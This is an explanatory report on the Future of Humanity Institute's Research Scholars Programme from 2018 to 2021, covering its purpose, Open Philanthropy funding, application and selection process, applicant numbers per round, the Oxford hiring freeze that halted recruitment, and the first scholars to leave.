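# How the Future of Humanity Institute Recruited and Selected Its Research Scholars, 2018 to 2021

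## What was the Research Scholars Programme, and why did FHI create it?

The Research Scholars Programme (RSP) gave early-career researchers two-year salaried posts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at the University of Oxford. It started in October 2018 under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Scholars mostly chose their own research topics, and FHI asked them to do so with humanity's long-term future in mind. The institute ran three rounds of applications, the last in 2020, and stopped recruiting when it could no longer hire.

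### FHI and its research areas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study very large questions, such as what might cause human extinction and what future technology could make possible. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy but came to employ far more non-philosophers than philosophers, according to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg (2024). FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

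In its update for autumn 2017, a year before RSP began, FHI named four focus areas: AI safety, AI strategy, biorisk and macrostrategy. AI strategy later became known as AI governance, and biorisk as biosecurity.

AI safety is technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. AI governance is research on the policies, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. Sandberg writes that FHI took up governance because a technical solution to AI safety would not ensure that people developed and deployed AI safely. According to *About us*, by the Center for the Governance of AI, FHI's governance team concentrated on the political problems that could follow from AI with effects as deep as those of the industrial revolution. Biosecurity is work on preventing and preparing for dangerous pandemics, natural or engineered. FHI's biosecurity researchers also advised policymakers,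 according to the institute's *Biosecurity Research Group* page.

Macrostrategy was FHI's name for the study of which present actions matter most for the long-term future. On its *Macrostrategy Research Group* page, the institute included existential risk (events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), population ethics, game theory and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life). But FHI staff also used the word for a way of choosing between projects in any field, and RSP depended on this wider use. On the *Research Scholars Programme* page, FHI told applicants that their work did not have to be macrostrategy research, or even research, as long as they chose it by thinking about long-term consequences first. A scholar who studied pandemics could therefore count as doing "macrostrategy-driven" work, which makes it harder to sort the scholars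 by field.

### Why FHI wanted a training programme

According to Sandberg, FHI's vacancies attracted plenty of interest, but staff often felt that the candidates concentrated on narrow topics and had too little interest in connecting their research with other work. FHI set up RSP to address this. Promising young researchers would spend two years at the institute, learning from its mix of disciplines and adding to it.

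Sandberg wrote this six years after the launch, in a report he describes as his own perspective, neither unbiased nor complete. He gives no figures on the applicants. Still, his explanation fits what FHI told people at the time. In the summer of 2018, a user of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, reposted Cotton-Barratt's text for possible applicants in *FHI Research Scholars Programme* (2018). Cotton-Barratt asked readers whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world within two decades, what the industrial revolution could teach, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect humanity. No single discipline covers those questions. He wrote that the programme would offer mentorship to help scholars "develop judgement about what to work on".

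Cotton-Barratt began RSP with an implicit theory of change, an idea in his head of how the programme's activities would lead to the results he wanted. He described it in *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), a question-and-answer thread from September 2020 on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A large part of the theory was the belief that something of this general kind would be valuable, and that he could find out what by trying. He discussed parts of it with colleagues before the launch and with the scholars once they arrived. The people who later helped run the programme formed implicit theories of their own.

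He left so much unwritten because a person's best attempt at stating a plan can be cruder than the intuition behind it, and colleagues may then follow the cruder version. But he accepted that an explicit theory makes it easier for people to agree on priorities and notice mistakes, and he suspected that he erred towards saying too little. He expected the programme to settle on a shared, explicit theory as it matured.

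Cotton-Barratt's account of the programme's purpose goes further than Sandberg's. When another questioner described a shortage of experienced people to mentor would-be researchers, he broadly agreed, and said that his sense of this bottleneck was part of why he had moved from research to mentoring. But he did not think the need was mainly for researchers. In his view, effective altruism lacked people who were good at working out what to do among innumerable possibilities. Research was one use for that skill, and he accepted that grant-making and organisational strategy were others.

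Sandberg describes a shortage of suitable recruits at FHI, while Cotton-Barratt describes a lack of good judgement across the whole movement. The programme could have been meant to address both, but its terms fit the second better. FHI welcomed applicants who planned careers in policy, grant-making or community-building, as long as they were willing to do some research during the two years. If the institute had only wanted better candidates for its own vacancies, it would have had little reason to take them.

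When asked what success would look like after ten years, Cotton-Barratt imagined scholars using their free time to start a stream of major new projects. He also thought the programme might fail because scholars did fairly good things but would, on average, have done more elsewhere. Perhaps ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation, or RSP would have fostered too inward-looking a community. To find out, the managers tracked where scholars went next, surveyed them, and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. They did not plan to publish the results, because with such a small group this could put the scholars' privacy at risk.

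### The terms of the post

FHI placed the programme somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship. Scholars were employees on two-year contracts, with salaries that depended on experience, and they could leave early for another opportunity. Those with significant research experience were senior research scholars and the rest were research scholars, though in practice both grades did much the same work. By law scholars had to live in the UK, and in normal times FHI expected them in the office about three days a week. FHI could apply for visas for applicants from abroad. Part-time work was sometimes possible, but fully remote work was not.

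Within those limits scholars divided their time between research, study, applied work (advising a government, say, or running a workshop) and planning their own careers and projects. They largely set the balance themselves. The formal structure, as FHI described it around the time of the 2020 round, left most of the week free:

- Four times a year, scholars could take on a discrete research project for six weeks under a supervisor. These project cycles were optional.
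- In the second year, each scholar chose a major project lasting three to six months, with the emphasis on producing something of practical use.
- A personal advisor met the scholar every fortnight to discuss plans and offer support.
- Every quarter, scholars reviewed their progress with an advisory board of their own choosing.

There were also weekly check-ins, fortnightly seminars on work in progress, occasional retreats and money for research trips.

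FHI added some of these features after 2018. The programme offered a two-year term, employment and mentorship from the beginning. It had added retreats and research visits by mid-2019, when FHI mentioned both in a job advertisement for a new project coordinator. The six-week cycles, major project, quarterly reviews and advisory boards were in place by August 2020, when the programme's project manager, Rose Hadshar, listed them for prospective applicants in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020). It is less clear when each began, though nobody can have done a second-year major project before October 2019, when the first scholars reached their second year. The personal advisor is even harder to date, and may have grown out of the original mentoring.

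Hadshar's post also suggests why the managers might have added structure. She collected comments from about eleven of the nineteen scholars who had joined by then, and warned that they were probably not representative. Several liked the freedom most but also found it hard to handle. One scholar with a mathematics degree had expected to cope well, having written a thesis with little supervision. But the thesis supervisor had supplied the theorem to aim at, and anyone could check whether a proof worked. At FHI the same scholar could use any method from any discipline and had few ways of telling whether the work was going well. Another complained, by contrast, that talks and seminars took up too much of the first year. A third, one of the few philosophers in the group, missed having senior colleagues in the same subject. This last complaint suggests a drawback of the breadth FHI wanted, because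 a programme that drew people out of their specialisms had less to offer those who wanted to go deeper into one.

### How Open Philanthropy's 2018 award paid for the launch

The money came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that had already recommended grants to FHI for biosecurity in 2016 and general support in 2017. In July 2018 it recommended awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts would let FHI recruit for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt and keep or attract researchers in biosecurity and AI governance. FHI was already advertising RSP by then, with a deadline of 11 July. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), which announced the funding publicly,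 is dated 10 October, the month the programme launched.

In its announcement, FHI put the total at up to £13.3 million and called it the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. The small difference from Open Philanthropy's figure may reflect later changes, since the funder updated the grant amount five times between November 2018 and January 2021. At the outset, £6 million was a firm commitment and the rest depended on hiring. FHI said the donation would help to launch RSP and cover its costs until 2021, but neither organisation stated how much of the money was for the programme, so the cost per scholar is unknown.

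The condition about hiring mattered because FHI needed the Faculty's cooperation to appoint anyone. Open Philanthropy eventually recorded commitments of $12,250,810. The full award would have been worth more than $15 million at any exchange rate of those years, so a good part of it was never committed. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant remained unspent, which he attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and its later hiring freeze. The promise to fund RSP ran only until 2021, so scholars who started two-year posts that year would need new money. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for the programme in 2021.

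### Other ways into FHI

FHI's research teams also hired people directly. In 2017 and 2018 the institute advertised research fellowships in AI safety and in macrostrategy, each for 24 months, the same length as a place on RSP. FHI expected different things of research fellows and RSP scholars. A research fellow in AI safety had to do technical research in that field. On its *Open Positions at FHI* page, the institute recommended full-time research posts to people already doing research that suited it, and RSP to people who did not yet have a doctorate or who had one and wanted to change fields. FHI also hosted visitors for about three months or more on separate fellowships in AI governance and in AI alignment, which is closely related to AI safety.

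The DPhil scholarships supported doctoral students at Oxford, where a doctorate is called a DPhil. FHI offered up to eight for students starting in the 2019–20 academic year, with full funding and a desk at the institute. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, candidates first had to win a place in an Oxford department, and FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply for the scholarship. These students could take part in RSP's activities, and RSP's staff also looked after them, so a count of the junior researchers in RSP's care includes DPhil students as well as research scholars.

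Unlike DPhil scholars, research scholars did not earn a degree. They could generally attend Oxford lectures, but not for academic credit. When a forum user worried that the lack of a degree would hurt life scientists, Cotton-Barratt agreed that careers in biosecurity seemed to depend more on formal qualifications than careers in FHI's other fields. He counted this as a point against RSP, but not a decisive one, because two years of exploration might help someone choose a better doctoral topic afterwards. FHI suggested that people who already knew what they wanted to work on might do better to start a PhD immediately.

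The Summer Research Fellowship was much shorter. Fellows spent about six weeks on a single project and aimed to finish with an article or something similar. Ough calls it a programme for undergraduates, but FHI said on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that it considered applicants ranging from people not yet at university to people with doctorates. Research scholars mentored the fellows and had helped to run the first FHI fellowship in 2020. Before that, some of them had worked on a summer fellowship of the same name at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate charity that shared FHI's offices. FHI did not open its own fellowship to applicants in 2021.

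## How were scholars chosen, and what were the selectors looking for?

FHI described how it chose scholars most fully in the material for the 2020 round, where it told applicants what to send, when they would hear back and what sort of person it wanted. A job description survives from 2019, but for 2018 there is little beyond an advertisement and two applicants' later accounts of the process.

### One application in 2020

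Applicants first chose a grade. FHI meant the research scholar post mainly for people who had finished or were finishing a first degree in a technical subject, though it also suited people with a master's degree or partway through a doctorate. The senior post was for people with a doctorate, or with a technical master's degree and further research experience. Anyone unsure which to choose could apply for both.

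The applicant then sent a CV, a covering letter addressing the selection criteria, the names of two referees (preferably including an academic) and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The statement had three parts:

- About 250 words listing concrete questions that the applicant was curious about, ideally ones with definite answers that a person could imagine finding within months or years.
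- About 250 words listing projects, in research or otherwise, that might be valuable for the world.
- About 350 words on each of two projects that the applicant could pursue, explaining why it would be valuable, how to go about it and what worried the applicant most about the idea.

The project ideas did not need to be polished, and successful applicants did not have to carry them out. FHI preferred the two projects to differ. It said that breadth of ideas and approaches would help an applicant, but that both projects could be in the same research area.

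FHI did not tell applicants how it would assess the application, so the purpose of each part is partly guesswork. A CV and references cover what someone has already done, which for a new graduate may be very little. The list of questions gave such a person another way to show ability, since a good question takes some understanding of a field but no publications. Selectors could use the two longer descriptions to see whether an applicant could turn a large concern, such as engineered pandemics, into work that one person could begin, and whether the applicant noticed the plan's weak points.

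Longlisted applicants did a trial task while FHI checked their references. FHI did not describe the task in advance. In 2019, it had asked longlisted applicants for the senior post to write a short analysis, which it expected to take two to four hours. An exercise like that shows how people reason about a problem they did not choose, with little time to prepare. FHI then interviewed the shortlisted applicants, remotely or in person. In an interview, selectors can question an applicant about a doubtful claim and hear how they respond.

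The deadline comes from a short notice by the Future of Humanity Institute, and the later dates are those it gave applicants as its plan:

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September, noon | Applications close |
| Week of 14 September | FHI notifies the longlist |
| 28 September | Trial tasks due |
| Shortly afterwards | FHI notifies the shortlist |
| 6 to 8 October | Interviews |

FHI planned to pick its longlist within a week of the deadline. The previous round had drawn about 250 applications, and even at the minimum length, that many research statements would come to about 250,000 words. The selectors could have started reading before the deadline, but they cannot have spent long on each statement.

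### The three criteria

FHI wanted people who were "sharp and curious". It thought fascination often drives the best researchers, and told readers they probably fit this description if they read papers in several disciplines for fun, or liked to dive into a field because it was confusing or seemed wrong.

Applicants also had to pay attention to scope and long-term impact. Scope means roughly how much is at stake, such as how many people a problem affects. FHI considered habitual quantitative thinking a powerful tool for making decisions. It also hoped scholars would find it natural to think about long-term outcomes, because this would be useful throughout the programme and help the rest of the cohort. Of the three criteria, this one comes closest to asking for a particular outlook. An excellent biologist or historian may care deeply about the results of their work without ever judging a project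 by its effects on the distant future.

The remaining criterion was to be "engaged and proactive". FHI wanted people who would try things rather than freeze when they had too many options, and who would act on problems they noticed, partly because the programme was still fairly new. In its short notice for the same round, FHI wrote "engaged and conscientious" instead. The difference could matter, since conscientiousness is more about finishing things than starting them, but FHI explained only the first version and may not have intended any distinction.

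FHI's stated criteria put less weight on degrees than on these qualities. FHI listed no specific degree requirement for its ideal candidate and expected to accept some people who were still studying. But it called a technical degree a soft requirement and thought most successful applicants would have a technical background. It used "technical" broadly, to include biology, economics and analytic philosophy as well as mathematics, computer science and physics. Social scientists and historians might also be a good fit. Applicants did not need a first, the top class of British degree, though FHI warned that their chances might be a bit lower without one.

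FHI's ideal applicant had plenty of ideas and was unsure which to pursue. It pointed people with a settled topic towards a PhD. It also thought the programme might not suit people who wanted detailed management, or who had another opportunity that would teach them more or do more good directly. The warning about management had some basis in experience, since several of the scholars who wrote comments for Hadshar had struggled to organise their own work.

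### How the earlier rounds differed

In 2019 FHI described the senior post much more like an ordinary university job. Its formal job description, *Senior Research Scholar*, is undated, but in it FHI planned to notify longlisted candidates on Friday 22 February. That date fell on a Friday in 2019, and FHI expected its second cohort to start that September. The post paid between £32,236 and £36,609 a year. FHI required a master's degree in a technical field and some experience of contributing to publications or presentations. It listed as desirable a finished or nearly finished doctorate, a strong publication record, and research experience in more than one field.

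Applicants for the senior post wrote up to 1,200 words on three project ideas, explaining each idea's value, how they would pursue it and their biggest concerns. By 2020, FHI asked for the same explanations for only two ideas and had added the lists of questions and possible projects. This gave applicants more room to show what interested them.

It is harder to tell whether FHI relaxed its rule about degrees. The 2020 web page sounds more welcoming, but FHI wrote it to attract applicants to both grades, whereas the 2019 document formally described only the senior post. Even in 2020, FHI described senior scholars as people with a doctorate, or a master's degree and further research experience.

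No selection criteria from the 2018 round appear to survive. In his advertisement that year, Cotton-Barratt invited people who found certain very large questions compelling, and said that FHI would employ a few "talented, curious thinkers". He did not mention technical degrees, quantitative habits or initiative, but the advertisement was short and he referred readers to FHI's website for details. The LessWrong user who reposted it guessed that the programme would suit people with a research project they had wanted to do for a long time. Two years later, FHI was advising people with clear long-term plans to consider going elsewhere. The institute may have changed its mind, but the 2018 guess was the user's, not FHI's.

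*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted under a pseudonym in early 2019, describes one applicant's experience of the 2018 process. The writer had applied for 20 positions in effective altruism (EA) over twelve months without receiving an offer. RSP rejected the writer at the second of three stages, after a second work test. The application had taken 50 hours, more than any of the other 19. A successful applicant from the same year commented that theirs had taken 30 hours, not counting interviews. Both figures include preparation as well as the tests, and the 50 hours also include lost working time. Serious applicants evidently put in this much effort, though FHI did not necessarily expect it.

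### Why FHI turned people down

In late August 2020, while the last round was still open, forum user jacobpfau asked whether otherwise qualified applicants had made avoidable mistakes. Hadshar answered privately, and jacobpfau posted a summary in her thread with her permission. Some applicants had described the value of their research too narrowly and not discussed its long-term value. Some had seemed overconfident about their ideas, neglecting uncertainty and likely obstacles.

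This is a second-hand summary, two sentences long, with no indication of how common either mistake was. Presumably it drew on the 2018 and 2019 rounds. Both reasons match what FHI asked for. Someone who proposed a faster test for a disease, for example, might describe only the patients it would help, when the selectors also wanted to know whether it could help contain a much worse pandemic. The complaint about overconfidence is more surprising, because FHI had explicitly asked for the biggest concerns about each idea, at least from senior applicants in 2019. Perhaps some applicants treated this as a formality.

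People who already knew what effective altruists look for in a proposal may also have had an advantage, even if nobody on the committee recognised their names. After an earlier application to an effective altruist organisation, jacobpfau, who asked the question, learned that the proposal needed more detail about possible roadblocks. This was somewhat unexpected, given jacobpfau's experience of research proposals outside the movement.

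When another user asked how impressive the successful applicants' backgrounds and ideas were, Hadshar declined to answer, saying it was hard to express without going into lots of detail.

### Whether it helped to know the selectors

On 16 August 2020 a user called xyz123 asked in the same thread what percentage of scholars FHI had chosen from cold applications. Cotton-Barratt, answering from memory and without checking carefully, said he thought just under half of the people taken had been completely unknown to the selection committee before they applied. He said about half of the rest had had one conversation with him and usually no contact with anyone else on the committee.

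If he meant all nineteen scholars who had joined by then, about nine were strangers to him, about five had spoken to him once, and about five had had more contact. Max Daniel, a member of the first cohort, was in the last group. He recalled three to five conversations with Cotton-Barratt before his interview, the first in 2017, and a few brief online exchanges with another committee member. He had also applied to an organisation run by that committee member, using some of the same material in both applications.

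Nearly half the recruits were strangers to the committee, so it does not look closed, but acquaintances very probably had a higher success rate. FHI received roughly 400 applications in the first two rounds. For the two groups to have had equal chances, more than 200 of those applicants would have needed some earlier contact with the committee, which is hard to believe.

People who seek out a programme's director to talk about research are likely to be keener and better informed than the average applicant, and they might have won places anyway. Cotton-Barratt's recollection is not enough to tell whether the selectors chose them for those qualities or favoured people they already knew.

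By his own account, Daniel knew none of the eight people who joined with him even moderately well. He had met two at events but had barely spoken to them one to one, had heard of two more, and had never heard of the other four. This surprised him, but he was pleased because he tended to think effective altruism too insular. He had worked for an effective altruist organisation in Berlin since mid-2016 and had attended several of the movement's conferences. He considered himself moderately well connected, though less so than people at its main English-speaking organisations.

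Neither man was counting how many scholars came from outside effective altruism. Someone could read the movement's forum for years, or run a student group, without meeting the few people on the Oxford selection committee. Some of the people Daniel had never heard of may have been as involved in the movement as he was, but in a different city. Conversely, Cotton-Barratt could have met a mathematician through mathematics rather than through effective altruism. FHI's staff and supporters also publicised the programme on LessWrong and the effective altruism forum, so quite a few of the cold applications probably came from regular readers of those sites.

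The anonymous comments that Hadshar collected suggest that scholars' backgrounds varied. One scholar had led the research wing of an effective altruist organisation before joining. Another wrote that the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour" took some getting used to. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, is so common among effective altruists that the second scholar was probably fairly new to their circles.

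### University rules about credentials

FHI's appointments were university appointments, which limited whom the selectors could choose. In the institute's final report, Sandberg writes that having people from different backgrounds and disciplines proved valuable, but that Oxford's administrative structure made this difficult. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. Sandberg also complains that the institute could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as postdoctoral research at an elite university. He thinks this harmed minorities and in some cases practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to avoid such constraints.

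Sandberg is writing about FHI as a whole and does not mention RSP in this passage. He does not say how many cases there were or which posts they involved. His description of the rules cannot apply literally to the programme, since FHI was willing to employ research scholars who had not finished a first degree. The rules may have mainly affected more senior posts. If so, RSP could have let FHI hire people it would have struggled to appoint as research fellows, though Sandberg does not claim this.

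In its 2019 job description, FHI required a master's degree for RSP's senior grade. A self-taught researcher without one would have had to apply for the junior grade, however good their work. FHI also said in the job description that it particularly welcomed applications from women and from black and minority ethnic candidates, because they were under-represented in Oxford's academic posts.

Fixed-term contracts made it easier for FHI to hire people without a record. Sandberg says dismissing staff was basically impossible at Oxford, so the institute used contracts of two or three years to take chances on people who might not work out. He roughly estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 per cent of those it hired.

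## How many people applied and joined in each round, and why did recruitment stop?

FHI received about 400 applications in the first two rounds of RSP, and nineteen people started. Far less is known about the third round, in 2020, because a hiring freeze began around the time FHI was choosing that cohort. The programme does not seem to have completed another round.

### The three rounds

Most of the figures come from Hadshar's reply to a reader who asked, under her August 2020 post, how competitive the places were. She said she had replied in haste, and her application totals are approximate.

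| Round | Deadline | Applications | Starters | Start rate | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 July 2018 | About 150 | 9 | 6% | October 2018 |
| Second | Early 2019, before 22 February | About 250 | 10 | 4% | September 2019 (planned) |
| Third | 14 September 2020 | Unknown | Unknown (about 8 places) | Unknown | Spring 2021 (planned) |

The first round is the best documented. Max Daniel also recalled that nine people started, and gave the month as October 2018.

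Some of the second round's dates are inferred. FHI's 2019 job description scheduled interviews for March but gave the closing date only in the online advertisement. FHI planned to longlist applicants on 22 February. If it allowed about a week between the deadline and longlisting, as it did in 2020, the deadline was in mid-February. The job description covered only the senior grade, but FHI probably used the same timetable for both grades, as it did the following year.

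FHI then waited about a year and a half before its next deadline. FHI offered "around eight salaried positions" in its notice for the third round and expected people to start in spring 2021. Hadshar also gave eight as the target. FHI does not appear to have published how many people applied or started. If the third round had drawn as many applications as the second and filled all eight places, about 3 per cent of applicants would have started.

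The percentages in the table are start rates, meaning the number of people who started divided by the number of applications. According to another comment in Hadshar's thread, a few people declined offers, so an applicant's chance of getting an offer was a little higher than the start rate. For example, if three people had declined in the first round, FHI would have made twelve offers, and the offer rate would have been 8 per cent. Some people may also have applied for both grades, in which case there were fewer applicants than applications.

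The share of applicants who started probably did fall from 6 to 4 per cent, even though the application totals are rounded. Applications grew by about two-thirds between the rounds, while FHI took one more person. If the first round had drawn 170 applications and the second only 230, the share would still have been higher in the first.

FHI's summer fellowship was easier to enter than RSP, although the reader who asked about competition had heard that it was extremely hard to get into. In 2020 the fellowship took 27 people from about 300 applications, or 9 per cent. The 2019 figure in the same thread is 11 out of about 90, or 12 per cent, but that was almost certainly for the Centre for Effective Altruism's fellowship, since FHI's own began in 2020. The two figures may also have been calculated differently, because the person who supplied the 2019 figure called it an acceptance rate. Still,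 RSP took a clearly smaller share of applicants than either fellowship, which is not surprising, since it offered two years' salary and the fellowships lasted only a summer.

### Two conflicts over the cohorts

FHI called the people it was recruiting in 2020 its "second cohort", but Hadshar called them the third in her post of 11 August that year. Her numbering is almost certainly right, because she was managing the programme and gave separate figures for two earlier intakes, and the 2019 job description shows that FHI was recruiting between the first round and this one. FHI did not explain its numbering, which could be a mistake.

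The sources also disagree about the size of the first cohort. Hadshar and Daniel both put it at nine, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, published in 2020, announced that ten scholars were leaving that autumn as the programme's first graduates. It did not give their start dates or explain why there were ten rather than nine.

Scholars were allowed to leave early, so one of the ten might have belonged to the second cohort, or someone might have joined between rounds. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. FHI's DPhil scholars are a less likely explanation, since the first of them would have been only about a year into their doctorates.

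Nine is the better figure for the number of scholars who started in 2018, because Hadshar and Daniel counted starters, whereas FHI counted people who left two years later. Nine also agrees with the total of nineteen scholars in Hadshar's post. Hadshar and Daniel were colleagues writing in the same thread, so their counts were not entirely independent, but Daniel was describing his own cohort.

### Money for more scholars

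Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was meant to cover RSP until 2021, and the funder added to it before the third round opened. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, it recommended two grants in May 2020, together worth £1,298,023 ($1,586,224), so that FHI could hire future scholars. A committee that advised Open Philanthropy on effective altruism grants reviewed the proposal, and the funder combined the committee members' judgements to set the amount.

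For eight people, this would have come to about £162,000 each over two years. The top salary in the 2019 job description was £36,609 a year, or about £73,000 over two years. Employers also pay pension contributions, national insurance and other overheads, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many scholars the money was for. But FHI seems to have had enough money to fill the third cohort.

In April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, under the title "Research Scholars Programs (2021)". The plural "Programs" suggests that the money was not only for RSP, so the total doesn't show how many RSP places it would fund. The grant was about twice the 2020 figure in dollars, and it came when FHI was already struggling to appoint anyone.

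### When the freeze began

Sandberg writes in FHI's final report that the Faculty of Philosophy froze fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. He says it applied to research scholars as well as staff and came as a shock to FHI.

A former employee, who worked at FHI from October 2021 to January 2023, discussed the freeze online after leaving. They mostly dated it to 2021, once to early that year, but also wrote that FHI had been unable to hire since late 2021. The dates may differ because people count from different events, such as the decision itself, the first appointment it blocked or the last person to arrive.

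Late 2020 fits the other evidence best. FHI advertised the third round in August 2020 and planned interviews for early October. It is unlikely to have done this if it already knew it could not appoint anyone. Sandberg gives no month, so his account is consistent with late 2020.

People could still have started in 2021 despite a freeze in late 2020. The former employee arrived in October 2021 but thought the job offer had come in late 2020. Someone whom FHI chose after the October interviews could also have had an offer from before the freeze and a later start date. Ough also says that the freeze was occasionally relaxed through negotiation, so FHI may have obtained permission for particular appointments. Some of the third cohort could have joined by either route, but it is not clear which one FHI used for scholars, or how many of the eight places it filled.

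The long wait between choosing people and employing them made the third cohort more vulnerable to the freeze. In 2018 the programme started about three months after the application deadline. In 2020 FHI planned a gap of at least six months, and the freeze appears to have begun during it.

The former employee also wrote that RSP tried to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 but could not. Interviews for the third round should have ended three months earlier, so this may have been an attempt to begin a fourth round, though it could also refer to trouble appointing people from the third. FHI wrote on the programme's web page that it expected applications to open in 2021. It said the timeline was more uncertain than in previous years, partly because of the pandemic, but did not mention a freeze.

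The employee was not yet working at FHI in January 2021 and probably learned of the failed attempt from colleagues. Their account of later events is more reliable, because they were in the office from October 2021. They wrote that RSP had still not been able to bring in new scholars since the April 2021 grant. Cotton-Barratt, the programme's founder, resigned from FHI in August 2021. The employee thought that RSP, already hurt by the freeze, mostly came to a halt after that.

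### Why FHI could not hire

The former employee blamed a breakdown in relations between FHI and the Faculty. As far as this person knew, FHI had money for new staff, but it had to appoint them through the university, and the university would not allow it.

Another participant in the online discussion thought the explanation was more ordinary. This person argued that all of Oxford had stopped hiring when the pandemic arrived, as universities often do when money is short, and that it might then have had to decide which departments mattered most. The participant seems to have deleted the comment, and only the parts that the former employee quoted in reply survive.

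The former employee replied that the freeze had affected FHI specifically. The Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good, belonged to the same faculty and worked in the same offices, but it kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. The other participant had anticipated this point, and said that the institute could hire only because a separate charity, the Forethought Foundation, helped it get around the Faculty. The former employee disagreed, believing that the institute had itself hired most or all of its staff as university employees. FHI also depended heavily on philanthropists, so a shortage of university funds was unlikely to be the reason for the freeze.

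The strongest evidence against the pandemic explanation is that the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, was hiring while FHI remained blocked. The timing also counts against it, since FHI was still advertising university posts in August 2020, months after the first lockdown. The pandemic could have caused some of the early delay, and FHI cited it when warning applicants about the 2021 timetable.

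Why the Faculty would single out FHI is harder to establish, because nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freezes were meant to throttle the institute's work. His article also gives some of the university's reasons for irritation. Staff used Gmail instead of university email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once failed to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, and the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These are small matters, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

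Cotton-Barratt held Bostrom partly responsible. In his resignation letter, which he later showed to Ough, he wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. The former employee recalled a letter from that month, very probably the same one, in which a senior colleague blamed the bad relationship with the Faculty for FHI's inability to hire or raise funds. Cotton-Barratt's view deserves some weight because he had run the programme that needed the appointments and was criticising his own side. It also suggests that the Faculty's hostility and FHI's neglect may both have played a part.

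The university has explained very little. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to speak to Ough. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had issued when FHI closed, in which it said that it regularly considered the best structures for research. In a similar statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, part of which appears in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the research team. Neither text mentions the hiring freeze, so the university has neither confirmed nor disputed FHI's account of it.

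Because scholars and many other staff had fixed-term contracts, FHI shrank quickly once it could no longer replace them. Its AI governance team, by then the largest in the institute, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017, the year before RSP began.

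## Who were the scholars, and did the balance of research fields change?

FHI seems never to have published a breakdown of its research scholars by field, though Cotton-Barratt liked the idea of releasing summary figures once there was more data. From public sources, one can name about twelve of the nineteen scholars in the first two cohorts and identify a main field for ten of them. That is too few to show whether the mix of fields changed.

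### Rules for sorting the scholars

The evidence consists of one announcement, a list of publications and some short professional profiles. The tables below apply these rules to it:

- A scholar's main field is the subject of the work they did on the programme. A later job does not settle it, and neither does work on COVID-19 alone.
- "Several fields" means that no single field clearly came first. "Unknown" means that there is too little public evidence to choose one.
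- A scholar's cohort counts as confirmed only if the scholar gave a start date. Otherwise it is an inference from when the person left, or from the date of work that FHI credits to the programme.
- Anonymous comments are evidence about the group, but not about any named person.

### The first scholars to leave

The Future of Humanity Institute announced the plans of eight of the ten scholars who left in autumn 2020. The other two did not want to make theirs public yet.

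| Scholar | Next step | Main field on the programme | Evidence for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at a technology policy centre; part-time master's in security studies at Georgetown University | Unknown | None found |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI | AI governance | Co-wrote two pieces on AI policy and research impacts |
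| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team while finishing a DPhil | Biosecurity | Wrote or co-wrote four pieces |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | AI safety | Co-wrote a technical paper |
| Max Daniel | RSP project manager | Macrostrategy | Co-wrote a paper on preventing human extinction |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a DPhil place in autonomous intelligent machines and systems; FHI affiliate | AI safety (probable) | Wrote a working paper called *Shared Safety Module* |
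| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute with a $200,000 grant | Forecasting (probable) | Probably built the forecasting platform Foretold.io |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | Unknown | None found |

Daniel is the only one of the eight whose start date is confirmed. The others probably belonged to the first cohort too, because Hadshar referred a reader to the announcement for what "our first cohort" had lined up. But at least one of the ten leavers must have joined at another time, and since the table names eight of the ten, it quite likely includes that person.

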